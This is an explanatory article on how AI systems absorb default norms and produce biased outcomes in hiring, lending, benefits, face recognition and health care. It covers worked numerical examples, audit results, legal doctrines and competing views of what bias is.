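# Bias and built-in norms in AI systems used across sectors, and how public bodies monitor them

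## What "normal" means in an AI system

Bias in artificial intelligence (AI) usually means that a system treats some groups systematically worse than others. Much of it starts with what the system treats as normal. AI systems learn defaults from examples, and these defaults determine what they produce or assume when nobody has specified the person, place or culture. An image generator asked for "a surgeon" will draw one of some sex, age and skin colour, though the request specified none of them. This may do little harm in a picture, but it matters more when an employer, bank or benefits office uses a system to judge people, because those who differ from the default may score worse for reasons unrelated to the job, loan or claim.

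Many such systems now run on general-purpose models, which one company trains once on broad data and others then use for many tasks. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) makes a text model's default measurable by averaging over the continuations the model is likely to write after a given prompt. These defaults lean towards the societies that supplied most of the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that four recent models estimated the differences between societies' everyday norms at less than half their measured size.

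### Three senses of "norm"

A statistical norm is what is most common in a dataset. A social norm is a shared judgement of what people ought to do or be. A legal norm is what the law requires or forbids. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) gives the example of a road where the legal limit is 65 miles per hour but the unwritten norm is for everyone to drive at 75. If a roadside counter recorded an average of 71, that would be a third "normal" speed, the statistical one.

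People can demand one thing of others and commonly do the opposite, and the definitions in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) account for this. Social norms are also harder to collect than speeds. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes them as dense (almost every act counts as acceptable or not) and quick to shift. It also notes that people enforce them largely through silence, avoidance and exclusion. These signals leave little text for a model to learn from.

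An AI system can turn a statistical norm into something that works like a social norm without anybody deciding that it should. For example, a developer may train a tool to predict which applicants a firm hired in the past, and the firm may then use the tool's scores to decide whom it ought to interview. The firm is then treating a score that meant "people like this usually got the job" as if it meant "people like this are right for the job". People also draw conclusions about what is right from what is common. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) cites research showing that people are more likely to say one should avoid an action if they believe most others avoid it.

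Language models can mix what is common with what is ideal, even when no firm has designed them to. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average amount, the ideal amount and "the first number that comes to mind" for 36 everyday quantities. In 24 of them, the spontaneous number fell on the ideal side of the average. That result is weaker than it looks, because many of the spontaneous numbers were near three whatever the quantity (3.7 calories a day, for instance), and for most items the ideal was lower than the average anyway. A second test avoided this problem by giving GPT-4 a hundred figures for weekly hours spent on an invented hobby, each with a grade. GPT-4 reported the average accurately, but its spontaneous number shifted towards the better-graded end.

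Some newer models distinguish fairly well between what is likely to happen and what should happen. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) built 697 scenarios, each with two candidates who had identical qualifications but differed in traits such as race, sex, class or age. They asked six models who was likely to be picked and, separately, who should be. Their score is the share of equal verdicts on the "should" question minus the share on the "likely" question, so a model that describes discrimination without repeating it scores high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged +0.55. GPT-5.5 averaged −0.14, mainly because it treated the candidates alike even when asked who would probably win. The average across models was 0.00 in hiring, but this may reflect the prompt more than the subject, because the "should" question there told models to select one candidate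 and every model leaned towards the one listed first. Bhargava and colleagues warn that a good score does not certify that a model is fair, and they concede that their standard, equal treatment for equal qualifications, is contested.

The text models generate can also change the norms they learned from. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes a loop in which models generate new text from training text that carries people's judgements of what is fitting, people take up some of that new text, and later models may learn from it.

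### From training data to a decision

Four steps lie between raw data and a decision about a person, and different organisations control them.

1. **Pre-training.** The developer, the organisation that builds the model, gathers and filters an immense body of text, images or audio and trains the model on billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months and tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Most statistical norms enter here, and the developer alone chooses the data.
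2. **Post-training.** The developer then shapes the model's behaviour with selected examples and with ratings, rewarding answers that people prefer. The raters' social norms come in at this point, along with the developer's own rules. Another firm may add a round of training on its own records.
3. **The deployer's instructions.** The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on people. It (or a vendor in between) writes instructions that the model reads before each case, such as "rank these applicants for a warehouse job", and picks the documents the model will see.
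4. **The decision.** The deployer sets the cut-off score, and settles whether a member of staff reviews the result or the score decides alone.

A bank can rewrite the instructions it gives an AI model in an afternoon, but it usually cannot inspect the model's pre-training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders in general know little about how companies develop their most advanced models. The bank, which is closest to the applicant, therefore often knows least about where a default came from.

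### Dataset bias and model bias

Dataset bias is a systematic gap between the data a model learns from and the people or situations it is used on. Model bias is a systematic difference in how a trained model treats groups, whatever its source. The two often occur together. In 2018 Amazon drew criticism over a résumé tool that had learned from past hiring that men were more likely to get the job. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) attributes this result to skewed hiring data and a model able to pick up gender from a résumé.

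A tool can have dataset bias and still work equally well for different groups. Suppose a developer trains a tool to check whether applicants' driving licences are valid, using applications of which 90% came from men. A firm then uses it on a pool of applicants that is half women. The training data do not match the pool, so there is dataset bias. But women's and men's licences look alike, so the tool reads both equally well.

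A flawed design can bias an AI system even when its training data are accurate and representative. Suppose a tool predicts job performance from school grades, and its training records match the applicant pool. In both, 95% of people come from schools where a high number is a good mark, and 5% come from a country where 1 is the top mark. The developer did not include country as an input, so the tool learns that high numbers are good. It is right for most people but ranks the second group in reverse order. In the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), US agencies list flawed assumptions about users and context as a source of bias, alongside faulty data.

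### The unbroken career

*Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (2024) points out that developers of résumé screeners commonly train them on earlier hiring decisions. Suppose a firm has records of 1,000 past applicants. It hired 240 of the 800 with unbroken careers (30%) and 20 of the 200 who had taken a career break (10%). A developer adapts a general-purpose model to predict who gets hired, using these records. No one gives the tool a rule against career breaks, but it learns from the data that 240 of the 260 hires had none, treats an unbroken career as normal, and gives lower scores to applicants with breaks.

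A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome being predicted. Here the base rates are 30% and 10%, but the outcome is a manager's decision. The firm never saw how the people it turned away would have performed, so these figures cannot show whether a break predicts poor performance.

Now 1,000 new applicants apply for 320 interviews. Of the 500 women, 150 have taken a break to raise children; of the 500 men, 50 have. The firm interviews the 320 applicants with the highest scores, none of whom has taken a break. They include 28% of the women who applied (140) and 36% of the men (180), although the tool had no data on anyone's sex and scored women and men without breaks alike. Deleting the protected trait fails here because other facts, such as career breaks, stand in for it, which Ferrara (2026) describes in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*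 as encoding through proxies. The cut-off did further damage, because the old managers hired one in ten applicants with a break and now none reach an interview.

The numbers are invented, but they reflect a real pattern. A survey covered by Euronews (2022) found women three times as likely as men to take a break for childcare. The difference is smaller for breaks of all kinds. Becker's Hospital Review's *Who's most likely to take a career break?* cites LinkedIn data in which the share of US women showing a break is about 43% higher than the share of men. HRreview's *Career breaks rise as CV gaps lose stigma* reports that more than half of workers had at least one gap in 19 million British CVs from a CV-building site. An unbroken career may therefore be the norm only among the people firms picked, not among applicants.

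Asking a chat model for its opinion would not reveal the problem. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 12 languages, and all ten leaned towards the view that candidates with employment gaps are equally capable. But agreeing with a statement is a different task from ranking résumés, and a tool trained on one firm's past hires can behave differently from a chat model.

A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law forbids discrimination. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine, including sex, race, disability, and pregnancy and maternity, but not career breaks. Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone less favourably because of such a trait. The Act also forbids employers to treat a woman unfavourably because she has taken maternity leave, so marking down a CV gap labelled "maternity leave" is legally riskier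 than marking down an unexplained one.

The interview figures also raise the issue of disparate impact, the American term for a rule or tool that is neutral on its face but has much worse results for one group. The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). According to FindLaw's summary, the US Supreme Court struck down job requirements that excluded more Black workers and had no link to job performance, without requiring proof of intent to discriminate. British and European law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. Under the European Union's *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006), an employer can defend such a rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim through appropriate and necessary means. The firm would have to explain how an unbroken career is relevant to the work.

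Legal norms also change. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion calling the federal employment guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. According to the National Law Review, the opinion does not change the underlying statute but does change how the executive branch interprets and enforces it.

### The same model on loans and benefits

Suppose a bank now buys the same model to screen loan applications. The bank wants to predict repayment, and a break from work that ended three years ago is of little use for that if the applicant has a steady salary today. A current break may be more relevant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the US rules for lenders, makes a similar distinction. Its *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* allows a creditor to consider how much an applicant earns and whether the income will probably continue,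 but not to use assumptions or group statistics about who will have children and therefore earn less. So "normal" has to be based on the applicant's own finances, even if the group statistic is accurate.

This rule has changed too. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* (2012) stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", the lending counterpart of disparate impact, while the current text states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for one. An unchanged model could therefore be subject to a different legal standard.

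A benefits office might use the model to flag unusual claims. People claim sickness or unemployment benefit because their work has stopped, so a model whose norm is an unbroken work record will flag nearly every honest claimant. European law on workplace benefit schemes expressly covers people whose work has been interrupted by illness, maternity, accident or involuntary unemployment. Retraining the model on past claimants would correct the statistics, but the model could still flag valid claims of a rare kind. In this office, "normal" should mean that the claimant meets the conditions of entitlement.

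### Bias audits and monitoring

A bias audit tests how a system's results differ between groups at one point in time. In the usual form that Ferrara describes, the auditor picks a measure, computes it on a set of test cases and compares the result with a fixed threshold. The choice of measure is disputed. One common threshold is the four-fifths rule, under which the lower selection rate should be at least 80% of the higher one. The hiring tool narrowly fails, because its lower rate of 28% is about 78% of its higher rate of 36%. When groups are small, chance alone can move a result across the threshold.

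Monitoring means checking a system repeatedly while it is in use. Developers keep updating models after release, and applicants change too. In the British CV data, the share of jobseekers with a break of a year or more rose from 18% in 2020 to 24% in 2025. Suppose an auditor had examined the hiring tool earlier, when 100 of the 500 women had taken a break instead of 150, and 40% of applicants with unbroken careers reached an interview, as they do now. The firm would then have interviewed 32% of the women and 36% of the men, a ratio of 89%, and the same model would have passed the test it later fails.

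## Three views of what bias in AI is

The hiring tool selects 28% of the women who apply for interview and 36% of the men. People who agree on those figures can still disagree about whether the tool is biased and what the firm should do about it. On the error view, bias is a defect that gives some good applicants the wrong score, and the developer should measure and reduce it. On the norm view, the problem began earlier, when somebody chose "people our managers hired" as the thing to predict, which made an unbroken career the norm. On the equal-treatment view, the tool scored women and men with unbroken careers the same way, and raising women's scores to close the gap would be discrimination.

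Many researchers hold parts of more than one view, but professions tend to favor different ones. In *Fairness Across Fields*, Valença and de Souza Santos (2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 articles from the human sciences. All 45 reviews defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in a system's results, and 19 treated it as a property that engineers can state mathematically. The human-science articles tied fairness to history, inequality and power. Valença and de Souza Santos had planned to ask which measures each field used, but dropped the question for the human sciences because it hardly applied.

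### Bias as a measurable error

The best-known evidence for the error view is an audit of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) first examined the collections of faces that developers used for testing. In one US government collection, intended to be geographically diverse, about 80% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women, so a product could fail badly on them and still get a good overall score.

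Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced test from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these countries have many women in parliament and their populations are towards one end or the other of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist placed each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types one to three counted as lighter and four to six as darker. In spring 2017 the researchers ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the share of each group whose sex each product got wrong.

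| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Overall accuracy ranged from 88% to 94%, which a company could have presented as good enough to sell. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gaps. But Microsoft's product also showed a gap on the South African portraits, which were comparable in resolution and included both lighter and darker faces. It made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women.

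In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and found that all three companies had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Overall error also fell, so these companies did not have to trade accuracy for fairness. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. The contrast suggests that naming companies publicly pushed them to act, but there are no 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, so their own progress is unknown.

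Even a simple error rate depends on which answers the tester counts. IBM reported a new error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

Guessing someone's sex is also a minor use of face analysis. Police and border agencies mostly want to know whether two photographs show the same person. A false negative is a failure to match two pictures of one person, and a false positive is a match between two different people. *FRTE Demographics*, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tracks differences in these errors between groups, reports that false negatives depend heavily on the photograph. They can occur when dark skin is underexposed or when a camera isn't adjusted for a very tall or short person. False positives vary between groups even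 in excellent photographs, possibly because the training data contained too few faces from some groups. This is encouraging for holders of the error view, because each cause suggests a repair, either better cameras and lighting or broader training data.

The repairs are incomplete. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms and found false-positive rates 10 to 100 times as high for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that different algorithms lead in the agency's latest results, but demographic disparities remain.

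Tests in Britain show how much the outcome depends on one setting. Police there run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an evaluation of the software. For that evaluation, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory used pictures of 401 people from casting agencies and the police cadets, rather than of people in custody. It searched for these people among roughly 180,000 police images balanced by sex and ethnicity. When the person was in the database, the software put the right image first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

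The differences appeared once the laboratory applied a threshold, the similarity score a match must exceed before the software reports it. At a threshold of 0.8, searches for people who were not in the database produced a match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. At 0.9 the false matches disappeared, but the software now found only 98% of the Asian, 91% of the white and 87% of the Black subjects who were in the database.

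The Home Office has since bought a replacement that can run at settings with no significant demographic variation. Software for scanning live crowds also showed no statistically significant demographic differences at the two higher of three thresholds, according to *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, Science & Technology in Policing's summary of a March 2026 laboratory report. Tests with about 400 volunteers can miss small differences. Still, because of this testing, the police now know which settings produce which errors.

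### Bias as a choice of norm

Measuring an error rate requires right answers to compare against, and people who hold the norm view ask who decided which answers were right. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a classic source for their argument, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied how people classify diseases, nursing work and race. They argue that every category favours some point of view and silences another. Once an institution has built its categories into forms, databases and routines, the people who use them stop noticing that someone chose those categories.

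Their starkest example is South Africa under apartheid. From 1950 the state assigned each resident a race, which affected where people could live and whom they could marry. Many people fitted none of the categories well, and officials could place members of one family in different groups. An auditor could have checked how consistently officials applied the rules, but the system would have been just as unjust if they had made no mistakes.

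A US algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra care shows the same problem without any intention to exclude. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined it in *Science* in 2019. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to receive the same score. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing".

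The researchers simulated correcting the disparity by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off for extra care with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Changing only the prediction target had a smaller effect. In a separate test, Black patients made up about 14% of the highest-risk group when a model predicted cost, and about 27% when it predicted chronic illness.

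This algorithm could have passed an ordinary audit, because it predicted its target, cost, about equally well for Black and white patients. The bias appeared only when the researchers judged the algorithm's scores against a different idea of what the programme was for. People who hold the error view can fairly reply that the researchers found the problem by measuring it, and that a better target reduced it.

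Often, though, no one has a better target. In *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, Buyl and De Bie (2022) give the example of a tool meant to predict who will commit a crime. Its developer has arrest records, but police arrest more people in groups they watch more closely. Without an independent record of who committed crimes, nobody can calculate the tool's true error rate for any group.

Sorting people into groups raises similar difficulties. Buyl and De Bie note that disability takes many forms, and that people may report their ethnicity differently depending on the time and place. Broad groups can also hide disadvantages within them. In one of their invented examples, men and women receive favourable decisions at the same rate, and so do lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people, yet darker-skinned women receive them less often than darker-skinned men. Dividing people more finely would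 reveal this, but the number of groups grows so fast that each soon has too few people for reliable statistics. The choice of groups therefore affects which disadvantages an audit can find.

Choosing a threshold also involves a judgement. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British forces complained that a more accurate version of their search system produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the one known to be biased. A laboratory can count the false matches at each setting, but it cannot determine how many false matches of Black women are acceptable in exchange for one more lead.

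Ragnedda and Ruiu warn of "bias laundering", in which an institution turns a political choice into a technical target, an auditor tests the system against that target, and the public then sees the choice as having an auditor's approval. They want auditors to establish who defined the problem, what alternatives were considered, who controls the system, who is harmed by its errors and who can challenge a decision. They also want affected communities to influence a system's objectives before it is deployed.

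This answer is less definite than an error rate. If every category favours somebody, a developer who learns that a system's categories do so still does not know which ones to use instead. Consultation may help, but the people affected can also disagree, for example because more interviews for applicants with career breaks would mean fewer for other applicants.

### Bias as unequal treatment

Advocates of the equal-treatment view hold that institutions owe fairness to individuals, regardless of how their groups fare overall. In the US Supreme Court case *Parents Involved* (2007), Chief Justice John Roberts argued against assigning pupils to schools by race, even to integrate the schools. He held that the state must stop discriminating by race in order to end racial discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results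 of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. Justice Antonin Scalia added that disparate-impact rules "place a racial thumb on the scales", because they push employers to consider racial outcomes when making decisions.

The hiring tool example supports this argument. If the firm used the simple remedy that Buyl and De Bie describe, it would add the same number of points to every woman's score until 160 women and 160 men reached an interview. Twenty men would lose interviews they would have kept had they been women. The twenty women who gained interviews would probably all have unbroken careers, because women with unbroken careers had the highest scores among those the firm had passed over. Mothers who took time off would still gain nothing. US law has forbidden employers to adjust employment-test scores by race or sex since 1991.

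Group totals can also suggest discrimination where a closer look finds none. Buyl and De Bie recall admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, when the university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Department by department, the pattern disappeared. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. A university that had raised women's scores across the board would have been correcting decisions that did not favour men in the first place. (One could still ask why the departments that attracted women had so few places, but that is a question about funding and career paths, not about the admissions decisions.)

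The view also holds that a model should report what the data show, even when the result is unwelcome. Its advocates often cite Google's Gemini image generator, which in February 2024 drew Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. Google suspended the generation of images of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Advocates of equal treatment thought the developer had let its idea of how society should look override the facts. A 2025 executive order on federal purchases of language models makes the same complaint. In 2026 the AI company xAI challenged Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination, partly on equal-protection grounds, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

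Statistical work defines the idea more exactly. US courts have used a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and critics found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white defendants. Buyl and De Bie recount its defenders' reply that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argue that it is often best to treat people of similar risk similarly, using the most accurate estimates available. A court that set a separate cut-off for each race to equalise error rates could detain one person and release another who posed a greater risk.

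Corbett-Davies and Goel also identify a conflict within the equal-treatment view. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a score that ignores sex overstates the risk that women pose. In this case, a court cannot both ignore sex and use the most accurate estimate. The judges' version of the view, which treats any use of a protected trait as suspect, supports ignoring sex, while the demand to report what the data show supports including it.

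Treating like cases alike also requires a test of which cases are alike. Buyl and De Bie observe that designing an unbiased test of similarity is as hard as building a fair system, because anyone who had such a test could use it to make the decisions. In the hiring example, the dispute is about whether an applicant who spent three years raising children is "like" one who spent them in the same job, and no one can settle that from the firm's records.

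### What each view concedes

Researchers who measure error acknowledge that their measurements rely on assumed categories. Buolamwini and Gebru used the vendors' two sex labels, an approach they call reductionist because it does not address transgender identities. They sorted faces by skin type partly because racial categories vary between countries and over time. They add that accountability should include consent and redress, which their audit did not cover. Lower error rates also do not guarantee careful use. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face misidentification as of March 2026, most of them of Black people, and identifies how people use the systems as a key part of the problem.

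Those who hold the error view must also accept the equal-treatment view's point that a gap in results may not be an error. *Gender Shades* could count every mistake a product made because the correct answer for each portrait was known. Without a known correct answer for each applicant, a gap in interview rates cannot show whom, if anyone, the tool misjudged.

Ragnedda and Ruiu, who hold the norm view, call existing technical audits necessary and would keep error rates by group in their own audits. Those who hold this view also have to make a harder concession to the equal-treatment view, which is that if no category or goal is neutral, neither is the goal of equal results for women and men. Supporters of that goal have to argue for it as they would for any other.

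Advocates of equal treatment have good reason to want the police software fixed. At the lower threshold, it produced false matches for Black women about 25 times as often as for Black men, which is hard to describe as treating individuals alike. Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that records can be a poor measure of what they stand for, as arrests are of crime. When that happens, a model that accurately reflects the records repeats their errors.

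Because of these concessions, the three views often agree on a case. The health-care algorithm was wrong on all three because it used a poor measure of illness, embodied a questionable idea of who needed help, and treated equally sick patients differently. The views conflict over the hiring tool because nobody has established whether a career break predicts how well a person will work.

### The questions that divide them

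The disagreements come down to five questions, and evidence can at least narrow most of them.

- **Where do defaults come from?** If they come from unrepresentative data, better data should fix them, as the error view suggests. If developers choose them, knowingly or not, someone has to justify the choice. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) asked two commercial image generators for 3,200 pictures of "a person", "someone" and similar subjects. More than 96% of the people in both sets were white, but Google's generator favoured women and OpenAI's favoured men. Widely shared habits in online images could explain the common result, while the split suggests that each company's own data or tuning matters too.

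- **Does bias carry from one sector to another?** If bias is a general defect in a model, a regulator who finds it in hiring should expect it in lending. If it depends on what each office treats as normal, every use needs its own test. Face analysis gives some reason for caution: vendors had sharply reduced their gaps in guessing sex by 2018, and a year later NIST still found large gaps across the industry in matching faces.

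- **Do shared models add harm?** Police forces across Britain search custody images with the same software, so one flaw can affect searches everywhere, and one repair can improve them everywhere. A holder of the norm view would worry about a single idea of normality reaching every office even if the software made no errors. An advocate of equal treatment might welcome a common standard, provided that it was accurate.

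- **Which measure applies?** The British software had no false matches at the stricter threshold, but it missed Black people more often than white people. COMPAS gave scores that meant the same for both races and made unequal mistakes. Someone has to decide which comparison counts, and the views disagree about whether that is a technical decision, a political one or a matter of principle.

- **Should unequal results alone count as discrimination?** Advocates of equal treatment say no, because a fair rule can produce unequal totals. Holders of the norm view reply that a rule can look fair only because everyone has stopped noticing whom it was made for. For the error view, a gap is a reason to investigate, and the verdict depends on whether the tool predicts good work. The firm with the hiring tool could find out by interviewing and hiring some applicants with career breaks and seeing how they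 do.

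## Where a model's defaults come from

A model's defaults can come from unrepresentative data or from developers' choices, depending on the part of the system. They can enter through the data a developer collects, its labels, the rule for picking among possible answers, post-training, or hidden software that rewrites a user's request. The error view best fits gaps in the data, while the norm view is about more deliberate decisions, such as those made in post-training and request rewriting.

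### Uneven data

For years, researchers mostly assumed that skewed data produce skewed models, because nobody had labelled the people in a very large training set. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled the people in a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. The labelling software found nearly 200 million people shown large enough to classify. About 42% appeared to be men and 35% women, with the rest unclear or mixed. The software failed to assign an ethnicity to more than half of them. White people made up about 28% of the total, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group.

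The captions were skewed too. The researchers picked out images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. Men appeared in these images 57% more often than expected from their share of the whole collection, Black people 51% more often, and Middle Eastern people about three times as often. White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often.

The team then tested whether such patterns carry over into models. For more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated how often captions with that word accompanied pictures of women rather than men. They compared these rates with gender bias in several CLIP models, which score how well a caption fits an image and were trained on the same collection. They also used Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a related collection, to make 100 pictures for each word. The rates in the training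 data predicted 60% to 70% of the variation in the models' gender bias.

This is good evidence for the error view, but it is only a correlation, because nobody retrained a model on a rebalanced collection to see whether the bias went away. The remaining 30% to 40% may come from subtler patterns in the data or from the models amplifying what they learned. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white. Collecting more data alone may not reduce the bias. Girrbach and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on a two-billion-image version of the collection were more biased.

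### Labels and markedness

A developer who uses CLIP to sort pictures supplies a list of categories, and CLIP will produce some result for any list. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), an early study, used it to sort 10,000 photographs of faces into 14 combinations of race and sex, three crime-related categories and four non-human ones. CLIP put 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women into the crime-related categories. The researchers then added the category "child" and ran the same model on the same photographs. In one age group, the share of faces in the crime-related and non-human categories fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, though it hardly changed in several others. Presumably CLIP had put some young faces in the crime-related categories because the original list had no better match.

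People writing captions also tend to leave out a trait unless it departs from what they expect, so they may write "a woman surgeon" but rarely "a man surgeon". Linguists call this markedness. The idea comes from grammar, where an English plural such as "cats" is marked by an extra letter. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) traces how scholars extended it to social groups, noting for example that American texts usually mention race only when a person is not white. A model that learns from such texts will see the plain word "surgeon" or "person" mostly where the writer had the assumed default in mind.

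Early studies measured this in several ways. *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2021) tested whether an older kind of language model would infer from the sentence "A person prepared a meal" that a man, or a woman, had prepared it. The sentence implies neither, but the model gave the inference a probability of 93% for a man and 24% for a woman.

For a model such as CLIP, researchers can check whether a white face fits "a photo of a person" better than "a photo of a white person". If the plain caption fits better, the group counts as unmarked. Balestri reports that Wolfe and Caliskan found in 2022 that CLIP matched white and male faces more closely with the plain word, and other faces more closely with captions naming race or sex. The result depends on the test, however. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) used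 artificial faces to vary one trait at a time. It mainly measured how well each face fitted captions naming a trait, such as "a photo of a friendly person". The baseline caption, "a photo of a person", fitted Asian women best and Black men worst, with white men, the supposed default, in between.

Cheng and colleagues looked for markedness in longer pieces of writing. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 self-descriptions by imaginary people from 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender, and searched for words that set each group apart from white people and from men. In GPT-4's descriptions, one white man had pale skin that reddened in the sun, and an Asian woman had almond-shaped eyes that seemed to hold the secrets of her ancestry.

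The models also used more words from a published list of racial stereotypes than Americans did when answering the same kind of prompt. The stereotypes they used were all neutral or flattering, such as "tall" and "athletic", so a check for insults would have missed them. The method treats white and male as the defaults from the start, so it can show how a model describes everyone else but cannot reveal a different default.

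### Picking the likeliest answer

A language model can give different answers to the same question. It assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and a sampling rule then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the rule favours the most likely option. Before picking, the rule raises each probability to the power of 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

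Suppose a model has learned to continue "The surgeon picked up" with "his" 70% of the time and "her" 30% of the time. At a temperature of 1, it will write the two words in those proportions. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities, giving 0.49 and 0.09, so "his" appears about 85% of the time (0.49 divided by their sum, 0.58). A temperature of 0.25 raises them to the fourth power, giving 0.240 and 0.008, so "his" appears about 97% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, "her" disappears, although the probabilities the model learned stay the same.

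A cut-off score can have a similar effect, as when the hiring tool's cut-off reduced the success rate for applicants with career breaks from low to zero.

But sampling cannot explain every narrow default. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, Van Nuenen (2026) compared relationship advice from four chat models with the top-voted human replies on the discussion site Reddit. The study used a temperature of 0.7, taken as typical of deployed systems, which turns a 70/30 split into about 77/23. If temperature were the main reason for the models' style of advice, lowering it should have made the style more pronounced, but repeating 500 cases at 0.2 changed the measurements very little.

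*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), which deals with chatbots' habit of calling characters Elara or Elias, cites a test that supports the same conclusion. After post-training, a model's answers to a given question all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions. That figure alone is weak evidence, because the questions tested factual accuracy and many had one right answer. Stronger evidence is that the answers stayed varied after the model was trained to imitate examples, but became less varied when it was trained on people's preferences. Post-training may therefore leave the sampling rule few distinct answers to choose from.

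### Post-training

In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to turn their preferences into scores. The developer then trains the main model to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the best possible result of this training:

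new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side is rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 100%, and β sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and 55% of raters prefer answer A while 45% prefer answer B. Under the usual scoring method, the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. If training leaves that gap unchanged, the model gives answer A 55% of the time, which matches the raters. If training multiplies the gap by 10, the model gives A 88% of the time, and if by 20, 98%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups disagree, this kind of training makes the majority's answer far more common than its share of support. This happens even though the raters who preferred B made no mistake, and without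 anyone having to decide that their answer was wrong.

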